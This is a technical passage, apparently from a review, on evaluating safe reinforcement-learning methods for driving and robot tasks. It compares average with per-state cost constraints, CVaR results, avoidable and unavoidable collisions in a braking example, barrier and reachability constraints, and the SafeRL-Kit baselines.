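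On Car-Goal, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 9.8%, within the 10% limit, but exceeded the limit in 47 of the 100 test episodes. The state-wise method exceeded it in only 8, with a return about a third lower. Ma and colleagues write that both Lagrangian methods satisfied their average constraints, but in their results only PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Goal did. The other three averages are above the limit, so a high number of dangerous episodes is to be expected there.

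Even the Car-Goal result is weaker evidence than it looks. When the average is almost exactly at the limit and episodes are spread evenly around it, about half of them will exceed the limit, many perhaps only slightly. An episode with 10.1% unsafe steps counts as dangerous just as one with 60% does. Feasible Actor-Critic also had a lower average, 6.1%, which by itself would reduce the number of dangerous episodes. A fairer test would have trained PPO-Lagrangian with a stricter limit until its average was also about 6%, then compared the number of dangerous episodes. The experiment shows that meeting the limit on average leaves many episodes above it, but not how much of the improvement came from giving each state its own weight.

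Ma and colleagues also plotted histograms of cost values during training, but only for Point-Button. The 10% limit corresponds to a discounted cost value of 10. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the histogram was roughly symmetric and peaked near 10, so about half the states in the batch were over the limit. This is expected with a single penalty weight, because the weight stops rising once the mean reaches the limit. Even more states were over the limit with CPO, while most were under it with Feasible Actor-Critic. However, a network estimated these cost values, and the researchers did not check them by running repeated episodes from the same states.

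A smaller experiment in the same paper did test individual starts. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. The researchers trained a policy under an average constraint, using only starting distances and speeds from which the car could stop in time. They then tested it from 10,000 starts on a grid and recorded which ones led to a collision. The map of safe starts did not match the region where stopping was possible. They give no count of the mismatches, but the design is good because it shows which combinations of speed and distance lead to failure.

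### What later measurements found

Later comparisons of Feasible Actor-Critic disagree. In 2023, Linrui Zhang and colleagues tested it against a method with a single penalty weight, and it had a lower average cost on five of six tasks. On their MetaDrive task, 0.66% of its test steps had a cost, compared with 1.85% for the single weight, and its return was slightly lower. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse on MetaDrive. Feasible Actor-Critic had a mean cost of 3.29 per episode, compared with 2.56 for PPO-Lagrangian, although Feasible Actor-Critic reached the destination slightly more often, in 68% of episodes against 63%.

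The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the single-weight methods used different underlying algorithms. Both results are averages over all episodes, so neither shows whether Feasible Actor-Critic better protects the worst starting states, which is the reason for using it.

In 2026, Tetteh and Fleming reported the distribution of costs in much more detail. They ran 100 test episodes per trained policy on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with a cost limit of 25, and reported both the mean cost and the CVaR at the 10% level, which is the mean over the worst tenth of episodes. On PointGoal1, where a simple robot drives to goals among hazards, CPO had a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. On PointPush1, where the robot must push an object to a target, SAC-Lagrangian, another Lagrangian method, had a mean of 8 and a CVaR of 76. Both means were under the limit, but both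 CVaRs were several times over it. Both methods also performed their tasks poorly. CPO's return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods, and SAC-Lagrangian's was about zero.

CarButton1, the only car task in their study, isn't such an example because all three methods also exceeded the limit on average. The methods' mean costs ranged from 49 to 143, and their CVaRs from 331 to 468.

The share of episodes within the limit can be just as misleading as the mean. In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94% of episodes were within the limit, but the CVaR (here, the mean cost of the ten worst episodes) was 116.2. Four of those ten episodes were within the limit and contributed at most 100 of the total cost of 1,162, so the six unsafe episodes had an average cost of at least 177. With one hazard, fewer episodes were within the limit (90%), but the CVaR was only 40.9. Each setting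 had a single training run, so the comparison illustrates that a higher share of episodes within the limit can occur with a higher CVaR, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding hazards.

These figures are for whole episodes, not individual states. The policies were deterministic and every episode had a new layout, so the layout probably explains much of why some episodes had more constraint violations than others. But each policy drove each layout only once, and some of the difference may come from events later in the episode.

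In road driving, too, a few episodes can account for most of the cost. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a PPO-Lagrangian run on the easiest MetaDrive setting with a mean cost of 136.8 over 20 test episodes. Only five episodes exceeded the limit of 25, so those five must have averaged more than 470.

Hu and colleagues come closest to breaking down driving results by starting state. They tested each policy 50 times in each of four road layouts. Their method, which adds a check on the next few states to the usual average constraint, had a mean cost of 0.02 when joining from a ramp, 0.12 on sharp left turns, 0.64 at intersections and 0.88 at roundabouts. The average across all four is about 0.4, which isn't close to the cost in any of them. PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 0.04 on the ramp and 1.82 in each of the other three layouts. Three identical values from separate tests are unlikely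 and may be a copying error, so they are weak evidence.

### Does protecting every state cost reward?

Ma and colleagues prove that, if every possible starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the per-state limit also meets the average limit. This follows because if every cost value is at most d, their average is also at most d.

They also claim that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the reward and cost functions, the best state-wise safe policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that is safe on average. When every starting state is feasible, this can be true only if the two earn the same reward. Every state-wise safe policy is then also safe on average, so the best one can't earn more than the best policy that is safe on average, whatever the shape of the reward and cost functions.

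Applying the limit to each starting state, rather than to the average over them, generally lowers the reward. Suppose a car starts equally often in an open yard and a cluttered one. The open yard has one route, which earns 10 at no cost. The cluttered yard has a slow route that also earns 10 at no cost, and a fast route that earns 20 at a cost of 50. With an average limit of 25, the car can take the fast route every time, for a mean cost of 25 and a mean reward of 15. With a limit of 25 from each start, it can take the fast route only half the time, and the mean reward falls to 12.5. The two limits give the same reward only when at least one of the best policies under the average limit also meets the limit from every start.

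The proof of the reward claim relies on a lemma that is false as printed. According to the lemma, if a function f(x, y) is convex (bowl-shaped) in x and y together, then its minimum over y is a concave (dome-shaped) function of x. But for f = x² + y², the minimum over y is x², which is convex. The inequalities that follow depend on the minimum being concave, so the proof doesn't establish the claim.

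If some starts are infeasible, a state-wise safe policy could earn more reward than a policy that meets the limit on average, because the per-state limit excludes those starts while the average limit still counts them. If 10% of starts have an unavoidable cost of 200, they add 20 to the mean cost, and the average limit is 25. A policy under the average limit must then keep its mean cost from the remaining starts below about 5.6, whereas the per-state limit would allow 25 from each. The state-wise safe policy could earn more reward only by having a higher mean cost overall.

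The experiments are inconclusive because trained policies fall short of the best possible ones. Feasible Actor-Critic earned less reward than every other method on Car-Goal and Point-Button, but the most on three tasks where a simulated robot had to walk or run below a speed limit. Ma and colleagues present the higher reward on those three tasks as a strength of the method, and it may be, but better or more stable training could explain it without the theorem.

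### Other reasons a policy fails from particular states

Replacing the average limit with a per-state limit doesn't guarantee safety from every state, because the policy still has to learn how to act from each one. If a starting state occurs once in 1,000 episodes and each training batch contains 20 episodes, that state appears in about one batch in 50. Even if the policy violates the rule at all 1,000 steps from that start, the mean cost per episode rises by only 1. The training algorithm therefore gets few samples from that state and only a weak signal to improve the policy's behavior there.

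Caution during training can leave more states unsafe. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes an agent in a small grid world that soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two squares. It avoided failure but never reached the goal. A second agent, given accurate information about how safe each state was, explored a larger area. A driving policy that learns to stay near its starting point would likewise commit few violations but get almost no training on the rest of the road.

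Jiaming Zhang and colleagues explain that, as training changes which states the car visits, a network that assigns penalties to states can lose the penalty it learned for a state that is still hazardous. They add that such a network may also extend a high penalty to safe states next to a hazard. The policy may therefore become less safe in some states and needlessly cautious in others.

Errors in the learned cost value can also leave states unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian can adjust its single weight using the costs it measures in complete episodes, where chance differences tend to cancel out, but a per-state method relies on the estimate at each state. If the limit is 10 and the network estimates a state's cost value as 8 when it is really 13, the method treats that state as safe, even if the network overestimates the cost elsewhere. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that accurate cost values are hard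 to learn. Linrui Zhang and colleagues identify such errors as the main weakness of Recovery RL, which switches to a separate safety policy when the estimated risk is high. On their MetaDrive task, Recovery RL reduced the share of steps with a cost only to 2.83%, from 3.81% for a policy trained without constraints.

These errors are more likely when the cost counts only collisions, because a near miss then adds nothing to it. Hu and colleagues use such a cost, but they also label some states as dangerous before a collision happens, using rules about speed, heading and time to collision. They then train a second network to check five-step stretches of driving against those labels. Their method had a mean cost of 1.31, about half that of PPO-Lagrangian, and reached the destination in 91% of episodes. They don't report results without the early labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement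 comes from them.

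## Telling avoidable violations from unavoidable ones

A crash from a particular state counts against a policy only if another policy could have avoided it from there. Emergency braking is the simplest example. A car is heading straight for a stationary obstacle, it can brake at up to a = 5 metres per second squared (m/s²), and it can't steer. From speed v, the shortest distance in which it can stop is

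$$x_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{v^2}{10}$$

This comes to 10 metres at 10 metres per second (m/s) and 40 metres at 20 m/s.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s. If the obstacle is 8 metres away, the car hits it at about 4.5 m/s even with full braking, so no policy can avoid the crash. If the obstacle is 12 metres away, full braking stops the car with 2 metres to spare, but a policy that brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres and hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. The avoidable crash has the lower impact speed, so an evaluator can't identify it from the impact speed. A binary cost doesn't distinguish the crashes either, because it is 1 for both.

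### The feasible region and the region a policy keeps safe

The feasible region is the set of all feasible states. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from the set of states that one particular policy π keeps safe:

$$S_f=\{s:\text{some policy never breaks the rule from } s\}$$

$$S_f^{\pi}=\{s:\pi \text{ never breaks the rule from } s\}$$

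*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses the same two definitions. They are stricter than Ma and colleagues' definition, which allows a cost value up to the limit. For collisions, the stricter definitions are easier to interpret because they don't depend on a choice of limit.

The states from which a policy can stay safe always lie inside the feasible region, because a state is feasible if any policy can stay safe from it. In the braking task, the feasible region contains every state with a distance of at least v²/10. (The caption to the braking figure in Feasible Actor-Critic reverses this inequality, but the appendix has it right.) The policy that brakes at 4 m/s² keeps the car safe only at distances of at least v²/8, so a better policy would have avoided any crash that starts between the two distances. This gap runs from 10 to 12.5 metres at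 10 m/s, and from 40 to 50 metres at 20 m/s.

Whether a crash is unavoidable depends on how well the car can brake and steer. On a wet road that halves the maximum deceleration, the car needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so a start 12 metres from the obstacle becomes infeasible. If the car can steer and there is room beside the obstacle, a start at 8 metres may become feasible. An evaluator who calls a crash unavoidable should therefore state the assumed braking, steering and road surface.

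Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on the moment from which the evaluator judges it. When the car starts 12 metres away and brakes at 4 m/s², it is still travelling at about 4.5 m/s with 2 metres left, exactly the distance it needs to stop under full braking. Past that point, the crash is unavoidable. An evaluator who looked only at the last 2 metres would excuse the policy, even though braking harder over the first 10 would have prevented the crash. If the policy itself drove the car out of the feasible region, the violation was avoidable.

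### Running the policy from a grid of starts

In the grid test, the evaluator runs the finished policy from regularly spaced starting states until the car stops or crashes. Ma and colleagues used 100 distances 0.1 metres apart and 100 speeds 0.1 m/s apart. A run without a crash is safe. If the car crashes, the evaluator classes the violation as avoidable if the starting state was feasible and unavoidable if it wasn't.

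The table shows the results the test would give for the policy that brakes at 4 m/s², on a grid from 0 to 10 metres and 0 to 10 m/s.

| Result | Starting distance | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | At least v²/8 | 60% |
| Avoidable violation | From v²/10 up to v²/8 | 7% |
| Unavoidable violation | Less than v²/10 | 33% |

The policy crashes from 40% of the starts, but most of those crashes would happen under any policy. A fairer measure is the share of feasible starts (those from which a crash is avoidable) where the policy crashes, which is about 11%. This share still depends on the grid. Extending the grid to 20 metres would lower it to 5%, because the policy avoids crashing from nearly all the added starts. A map of the results is more informative than a single rate because it shows that the avoidable crashes lie in a band just inside the edge of the feasible region.

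An evaluator can misclassify crashes near the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable because a simulator may not follow the textbook stopping-distance formula exactly. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a braking task with a maximum deceleration of 10 m/s² and steps of 0.1 seconds. In each step, the simulated car travels at the speed it had when the step began, so it takes 5.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s, while the formula gives 5 metres. Between those distances, an evaluator using the formula would class a crash as avoidable even though full braking can't prevent it. Evaluators can avoid this error by also running full braking from every start in the same simulator.

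One run from each start is enough only if the policy, the car and its surroundings behave identically every time. If another vehicle may or may not brake, the evaluator has to repeat the run and report how often the policy crashes from that start.

An unavoidable crash can still be more or less severe. From 8 metres at 10 m/s, the car hits at about 4.5 m/s under full braking, at 6 m/s if it brakes at 4 m/s², and at 10 m/s if it doesn't brake at all. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method for training a policy to minimise total cost from infeasible states and, where possible, return to the feasible region. An evaluator can similarly compare the impact speed with the lowest one achievable from that start.

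### States with more than two dimensions

If the state consists of distance and speed, a grid with 100 values per dimension needs 10,000 runs. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a small race-track car whose state has five dimensions: two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. At 100 values each, the test would need 10 billion runs, which would take almost four months at 1,000 runs per second. Ten values each would require only 100,000 runs, but neighbouring starting points would be more than half a metre apart along a workspace 6 metres long. Each additional vehicle adds its position and speed to the state.

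It also becomes harder to say which starts are feasible. The race-track car must keep moving at 0.1 m/s or more, so it can't avoid danger by stopping. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, its tightest allowed turn has a radius of about 1.4 metres. Whether it can stay on the track therefore depends on its position, heading, speed and turn rate together, which a stopping-distance formula can't capture. Wang and colleagues recommend computing the feasible region numerically for systems with few dimensions and known equations of motion. Yang and colleagues note that the computing time for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that nobody can check every state of a high-dimensional system.

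Researchers usually respond by testing a slice, where they fix some dimensions and vary two. For a simulated unicycle with a four-dimensional state, Yang and colleagues fixed the starting speed at 1 m/s and the heading straight ahead, then varied the position around a circular obstacle. Yu and colleagues plotted slices for a drone at three vertical speeds.

A slice gives no information about the states outside it. In the braking task, a slice at 10 m/s would show a gap 2.5 metres wide, while the gap at 20 m/s is 10 metres wide. An evaluator who can compute only a few slices should include the highest speeds the car can reach, where braking too gently adds the most stopping distance.

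### Why a short look-ahead misjudges safety

Simulating only the next second or so and checking for a crash can miss a collision that is already unavoidable. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the obstacle is 30 metres away. After one second of full braking, the car has covered 17.5 metres and hasn't crashed. But it is still travelling at 15 m/s and needs 22.5 metres to stop, with only 12.5 metres left. It hits the obstacle one second later at 10 m/s. With a one-second check and a starting speed of 20 m/s, every distance between 17.5 and 40 metres would wrongly count as safe.

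In this task, the look-ahead is long enough if it covers the stopping time, v/a, which is four seconds at 20 m/s, because by then a car under full braking has either stopped or crashed. There is no such simple rule for a car that has to keep moving.

A short look-ahead can also make a policy crash from a feasible state. Suppose a policy brakes only as much as it needs to avoid a crash within the next second. At 20 m/s and 45 metres from an obstacle, the car could still stop, but the policy coasts because the car would travel only 20 metres in that second. After a quarter of a second, the car is 40 metres away and can avoid a crash only by braking fully. The policy coasts for another second, until the obstacle is 20 metres away and the crash is unavoidable.

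Ma and colleagues attribute the mismatch in their braking test to constraining only the average over starts, but a short look-ahead may also partly explain it. They constrained the distance at only the next ten predicted steps. A stop from 10 m/s takes two seconds at their maximum deceleration, so ten steps would be too few unless each lasted at least 0.2 seconds. The test can't separate the effects of averaging and a short look-ahead.

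Yang and colleagues define two regions for a policy. The initially feasible region contains the states from which the policy satisfies the training constraint now, and the endlessly feasible region contains those from which it also satisfies the constraint at every later step. With a one-second look-ahead, the state at 20 m/s and 30 metres is in the initially feasible region of a policy that always brakes fully, but not in its endlessly feasible region.

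They measured both regions for a planner that recomputes the best sequence of actions at every step, so that incomplete training could not affect the result. With a look-ahead of a few steps, the planner crashed from some starts inside the feasible region. As the look-ahead grew, the initially feasible region shrank and the endlessly feasible region expanded. At ten steps, both almost matched the feasible region. Ten steps were enough because they last one second, in which a car braking at 10 m/s² can stop from 10 m/s. With the weaker brakes of the running example, the car could stop within that second only from 5 m/s or less.

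### Barrier functions and reachability

Two other kinds of constraint summarise the distant future in a single number, so that the policy doesn't have to simulate it. A control barrier function B assigns each state a number, which is zero or less inside a region where the car can always remain. For braking, Yang and colleagues use

$$B=kv^2-x$$

where x is the distance to the obstacle and k is a constant that the designer chooses. With a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², k = 0.1 gives the exact stopping distance. With k = 0.2, the function demands 20 metres at 10 m/s, so it rejects the start at 12 metres even though full braking would stop the car in time. In their own task, with stronger brakes, the exact value is 0.05. They also tried 0.5, which demands ten times the necessary distance, and the region that the planner could use shrank accordingly.

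A barrier constraint also limits how quickly the car may use up its safety margin. Yang and colleagues allow the margin to shrink by at most a tenth per step (k = 0.1). If the car in the running example is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres from the obstacle, it needs 40 metres to stop, so its margin is 20 metres. Coasting for one step of a tenth of a second uses 2 metres, the most the constraint allows. The next step may use only 1.8 metres, so the car must start braking 58 metres from the obstacle, although it could still stop in time if it waited until 40 metres.

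The guarantee holds only if the car can always brake as hard as the barrier function requires. Yang and colleagues chose the rate of one-tenth by trial and did not verify this condition. An evaluator should therefore ask whether anyone has checked a published barrier function against the car's real braking limits.

Reachability analysis, often called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, asks how bad the situation will become at its worst moment. Let h be a number that is positive when the car is breaking the rule, such as −x in the braking task. The safety value of a state under policy π is the largest value that h will ever take:

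$$V^{\pi}(s)=\max_{t} h(s_t)=\max\{h(s),\,V^{\pi}(s')\}$$

Here s′ is the next state. The second form makes the value learnable step by step, because the worst moment is either now or later. The policy is safe from s if the value is zero or less. Under full braking, the value is v²/10 − x, which is +2 when the car starts at 8 metres and −2 when it starts at 12 metres. For the policy that brakes at 4 m/s², the value at 12 metres is +0.5, because the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so in their work a positive value means safe.

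A reachability constraint requires only that this value stay at or below zero. The car in the last example could coast until the obstacle was 40 metres away, then brake fully. This uses more of the feasible region than the barrier constraint does, but leaves no margin if the brakes are weaker than expected.

### How the regions change during training

Yang and colleagues also trained neural-network policies on their braking task and mapped the two regions as training progressed.

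| Constraint | What it requires | Early in training | After 10,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead of ten steps | No crash within the next second | Both regions are small, and the endlessly feasible one is smaller | Both are close to those of the planner |
| Barrier function, k = 0.05 | A positive margin that shrinks slowly | The two regions are nearly the same | Both are close to the feasible region |
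| Reachability | A next state from which full braking still avoids a crash | The initially feasible region is much larger than the endlessly feasible one | The endlessly feasible region has grown to about the size of the feasible region |

A half-trained policy can satisfy a reachability constraint in many states and still crash later from those states. The constraint allows any action that keeps the car inside the feasible region, even at its edge, and a poorly trained policy may then fail to brake hard enough on the next step. A barrier constraint forces the policy to react earlier, so satisfying it now is a better sign that the policy will keep satisfying it. Evaluators monitoring training should run complete episodes instead of counting the states where the constraint currently holds, especially with reachability constraints.

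These experiments were unusually favourable to the methods. The barrier function and the reachability function both used a stopping distance that was known in advance, so the policy only had to learn how to stay inside the safe region, not where it was. The results are also maps of a single two-dimensional task, so they don't establish how large the differences would be in traffic.

### Judging violations with only a learned estimate

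In most driving tasks, nobody knows the true feasible region. The 2024 survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* describes finding it as the main challenge for training under reachability constraints. Yang and colleagues still treat it as an open problem in 2026, because learned estimates often lack guarantees and methods with guarantees are hard to scale.

Learned estimates of the feasible region can be accurate on small problems. Yu and colleagues trained one for an object that moves along a line with limited acceleration, and it closely matched a numerical solution. For the drone, they compared slices of their learned region only with those from other learning methods. Yang and colleagues trained a reachability estimate for the unicycle, which gave a much larger feasible region than a barrier constraint did. Under the barrier constraint, the unicycle sometimes avoided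 the obstacle even from starting states classed as infeasible, so an "infeasible" label may mean only that the constraint is too cautious.

Judging a policy by its own learned region would be a serious mistake. Suppose a network perfectly learns the safety value of the policy that brakes at 4 m/s². It will give the start at 12 metres a positive value, because this policy crashes from there. If the evaluator reads that value as "infeasible", the crash will look unavoidable, and so will every other crash the policy has. Identifying avoidable crashes requires an estimate of what the best policy could do. The penalty weights in Feasible Actor-Critic grow very large at states the method can't make safe, so they can be misleading in the same way if training was incomplete.

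The usual learning rule also introduces an error of its own. To make learning converge, both Yu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use a discounted version of the safety value:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V(s')\}$$

The first term gives some weight to the present distance, so a fast car that is still far from the obstacle can look safer than it is. For example, a car braking fully from 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, in a simulation that lets the car run on past the obstacle until it stops, the discounted value becomes zero at a starting distance of about 35 metres. Even a perfect network would therefore class starts between 35 and 40 metres away as feasible, and an evaluator would blame the policy for crashes it could not have avoided. With γ = 0.999, the boundary moves to about 39.5 metres.

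Network errors add to this. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, points out that the learned value of a state may differ from what happens when the car follows the learned safe policy from there. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore treats a learned safe region as only a candidate. It shrinks the region using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets an error margin from a sample of test results. With a chosen level of confidence, the probability that a state in the smaller region is unsafe is at most ε.

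If ε is 1%, at least 99% of the states in that region are feasible, but the share of avoidable crashes among those that start there may be lower. The guarantee applies to the region as a whole, so the infeasible states may be concentrated where the tested policy crashes. If the policy crashes from only 2% of the region, up to half of those crashes could be unavoidable. The guarantee doesn't cover states outside the region, many of which may also be feasible.

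A formal proof can show that some starting states are feasible and that others are not. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) describes a way to prove a limit on a network's error over the whole range of states, which gives an inner or outer bound on the true region. If a proof showed that a learned stopping distance was never wrong by more than 1 metre, and the estimate at some speed was 10 metres, then starts beyond 11 metres would be feasible and starts closer than 9 metres would not. Starts between 9 and 11 metres would remain undecided.

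Without such a proof, evaluators can still settle many cases by experiment. From each starting state where the tested policy crashes, they can run the safe policy that comes with the learned estimate, other trained policies and a planner with a long look-ahead. If any of them avoids the crash under the same conditions, the violation was avoidable. If they all crash, it may still have been avoidable, because a better policy might succeed. To class a violation as unavoidable, evaluators need a formal bound or a physical argument, such as showing that the road was blocked and the car was too close to stop even with its best braking.

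The results should therefore include a category for undecided violations. Suppose a policy crashes from 100 starting states, and 30 of the crashes are proved avoidable by experiment while 20 can be proved unavoidable from physical limits. The other 50 are undecided, so between 30 and 80 of the crashes were avoidable. Testing stronger policies from the same states can raise the lower figure, and better physical bounds can lower the upper one.

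## Training methods to compare and the violations each leaves

The violations that remain after training depend partly on how the method uses the constraint cost. A penalty on average cost tends to leave violations where they bring the most reward, while a correction that looks one step ahead leaves crashes that only earlier braking could have prevented. An evaluation should therefore include baselines that work in different ways, since similar methods may share the same weaknesses.

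In their 2022 SafeRL-Kit comparison, Zhang and colleagues built five such methods on the same algorithm, TD3, which trains a policy together with critics and reuses stored experience. Below, Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of future reward when the car takes action a in state s, and Q_c(s, a) is its estimate of future cost.

### One penalty weight on average cost

PPO-Lagrangian repeats a cycle of three steps. The current policy drives a batch of episodes. PPO then makes actions more likely if they did better than expected on the penalised reward r − λc, while limiting how far one update can change the policy. Finally, the algorithm adjusts λ according to the gap between the batch's average cost and the limit d, and discards the batch.

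The Lagrangian method in SafeRL-Kit applies the same idea to stored experience:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,\pi_\theta(s)) - \lambda\, Q_c(s,\pi_\theta(s))\right]$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q_c(s,\pi_\theta(s)) - d\right]\bigr)$$

Here θ is the policy's weights, and the averages are over states drawn from the store. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for the policy and only 0.00001 for λ, so that the policy could respond to one penalty before the penalty changed. Reusing experience greatly reduces the driving needed for training. They trained for 0.5 to 1 million steps, while the Safety Gym baselines needed 10 million even on simple tasks. However, λ now depends on the critic's estimate instead of measured cost, so a critic that underestimates cost also keeps the penalty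 too low.

Both versions tend to oscillate. λ keeps rising while average cost is above the limit, so it is at its highest when the cost comes down to the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, λ falls, and the violations return. Ma and colleagues cite a control-theory explanation, in which λ accumulates too much past error, and a modified version called PID-Lagrangian, designed to correct this. A single saved policy may come from a cautious or a reckless phase of the cycle, so it is worth testing several policies saved late in training.

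In theory, the best combination of policy and λ solves the original constrained problem. This result holds only at the exact optimum and only on average over starting states, so it doesn't apply to a half-trained network with an inaccurate critic.

At each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit. It does this without a slowly adapting penalty weight. If no small change would keep the predicted cost within the limit, the designer has to supply a separate recovery rule. Ma and colleagues point out that CPO's approximations harm its performance. Its guarantee, like that of the Lagrangian methods, covers only average cost.

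### Correcting each action with a linear model

Safety Layer changes an action just before the car carries it out. It predicts the cost of the next step with a linear model,

$$c(s_t,a_t) \approx g(s_t)^{\top} a_t + c_{t-1}$$

where the network g estimates how much each part of the action, such as steering or throttle, would raise the cost. If the prediction exceeds a threshold ε, Safety Layer moves the action by the smallest amount that brings the prediction down to ε:

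$$a_t^{*} = a_t - \max\left(0,\ \frac{g(s_t)^{\top} a_t + c_{t-1} - \varepsilon}{g(s_t)^{\top} g(s_t)}\right) g(s_t)$$

Suppose the policy proposes a throttle of 0.8, g is 0.5, the previous cost was 0, and ε is 0.02 (the value in SafeRL-Kit). The predicted cost is 0.4, so Safety Layer cuts the throttle to 0.04, which lowers the predicted cost to 0.02.

The corrected action is safe only if the linear model is right and the danger can still be averted in a single step. Both conditions are unlikely to hold with a binary collision cost, which jumps from 0 to 1 on contact. A linear model can't reproduce that jump. And with 0.1-second steps, the next step's cost stays at zero until a car travelling at 10 m/s is about 1 metre from the obstacle, which is far too late to brake.

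The original method trained g on data collected beforehand. Zhang and colleagues trained it alongside the policy, because a changing policy visits states that the earlier data may not represent. They also kept the correction off for the first fifth of training, when the model would have been too inaccurate to help.

### Handing control to a backup policy

Recovery RL trains a task policy to earn reward and a recovery policy to reduce risk. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and a critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, Q_risk. The car carries out the proposal if the estimate is at most ε, and otherwise takes the recovery policy's action:

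$$a_t=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{task}}(s_t) & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,\pi_{\text{task}}(s_t)) \le \varepsilon\\ \pi_{\text{risk}}(s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm stores both the task policy's proposed action and the recovery policy's action. The task policy learns what follows from its own proposal, including any takeover, while the recovery policy learns from its own action. According to Zhang and colleagues, the task policy would otherwise keep proposing the same unsafe actions.

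Recovery RL can predict violations much further ahead than Safety Layer. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an accurate critic would trigger the recovery policy more than 200 steps before a certain collision. Late takeovers are therefore more likely to come from errors in the critic than from a short horizon. A timely takeover can also fail, because the recovery policy is itself a trained network and may not have learned to avoid the violation. Recovery RL guarantees safety only if the risk estimate is accurate and the recovery policy can avoid a violation from every state in which it takes over.

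An evaluator can separate these failures by recording which policy was in control before each crash. If the recovery policy never took over, the critic or its threshold was at fault. If the recovery policy took over while the state was still feasible, it drove badly.

### A weight for each state

Feasible Actor-Critic replaces the single λ with a network that outputs a weight λ(s) for each state. If the algorithm kept these weights in a table, the update for one state would be

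$$\lambda(s) \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda(s) + \eta\,[Q_c(s,\pi(s)) - d]\bigr)$$

On an open stretch of road, the expected cost is below the limit and the weight falls to zero. Where the limit prevents the car from earning more reward, the weight settles at a positive value. From an infeasible state, no policy can bring the expected cost down to the limit d, so every update raises the weight and it never settles. With a step size of 0.01 and an expected cost 5 above the limit, the weight grows by 0.05 per update, reaching 50 after 1,000 updates. The reward then hardly matters in that state, and the policy learns to minimise cost there.

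Ma and colleagues use the growth of the penalty weight to identify infeasible states, but training always stops at a finite weight, so they have to choose a cutoff. The theory also assumes accurate cost values and strong duality, meaning that suitable penalty weights can recover the best constrained policy. They acknowledge that strong duality may fail in complex tasks, but report that weight growth still worked as an indicator in their experiments.

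The method reduced violations on Safety Gym, but it requires training a second network, and Zhang and colleagues found that this network's weights could fluctuate during training.

### One fixed, large penalty

Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in SafeRL-Kit, avoids adapting the weight at all. It trains the policy to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \kappa \max\{0,\ Q_c(s,\pi(s)) - d\}\right]$$

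with κ fixed at 5. The penalty applies separately in each state and only to the part of the cost above the limit. A low cost in one state therefore can't make up for a high cost in another.

Raising κ above a certain threshold does not change the solution. Suppose a risky gap earns 30 more reward than a detour and has an expected cost 10 above the limit. With κ = 2, the penalty is 20 and the car takes the gap. With κ = 5, the penalty is 50 and the car takes the detour, as it would with any larger κ. More generally, the theorem behind the method shows that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the largest optimal Lagrange weight.

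κ must be strictly larger than that weight. For example, the optimal weight is 1 when minimising x subject to x ≥ 0. With κ = 1, every negative x gives the same penalised cost as x = 0, so the penalty doesn't enforce the constraint. This matters little in practice, since designers can choose a larger κ. Infeasible states are a more serious limitation because they have no finite optimal weight, so no κ is large enough for the theorem to apply to them. The designer also doesn't know the required value before training.

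With a limit as low as 0.1, nearly all predicted cost exceeds it, so EPO comes close to the fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues argued against. EPO still differs in that a separate critic predicts the cost, and a policy already under the limit gains nothing by becoming more cautious.

### The 2022 comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained each method with five seeds, for 500,000 steps on SpeedLimit and 1 million on MetaDrive, where they doubled the usual traffic density. The table gives their means and 95% confidence intervals.

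| Method | SpeedLimit reward | SpeedLimit cost per episode | MetaDrive success rate | MetaDrive cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer | 652 ± 11 | 76.3 ± 9.1 | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 12.9 ± 1.1 |
| Recovery RL | 624 ± 100 | 187.1 ± 96.5 | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 14.2 ± 1.9 |
| Lagrangian | 566 ± 69 | 7.3 ± 3.1 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 9.2 ± 4.9 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 632 ± 35 | 7.8 ± 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 3.3 ± 0.5 |
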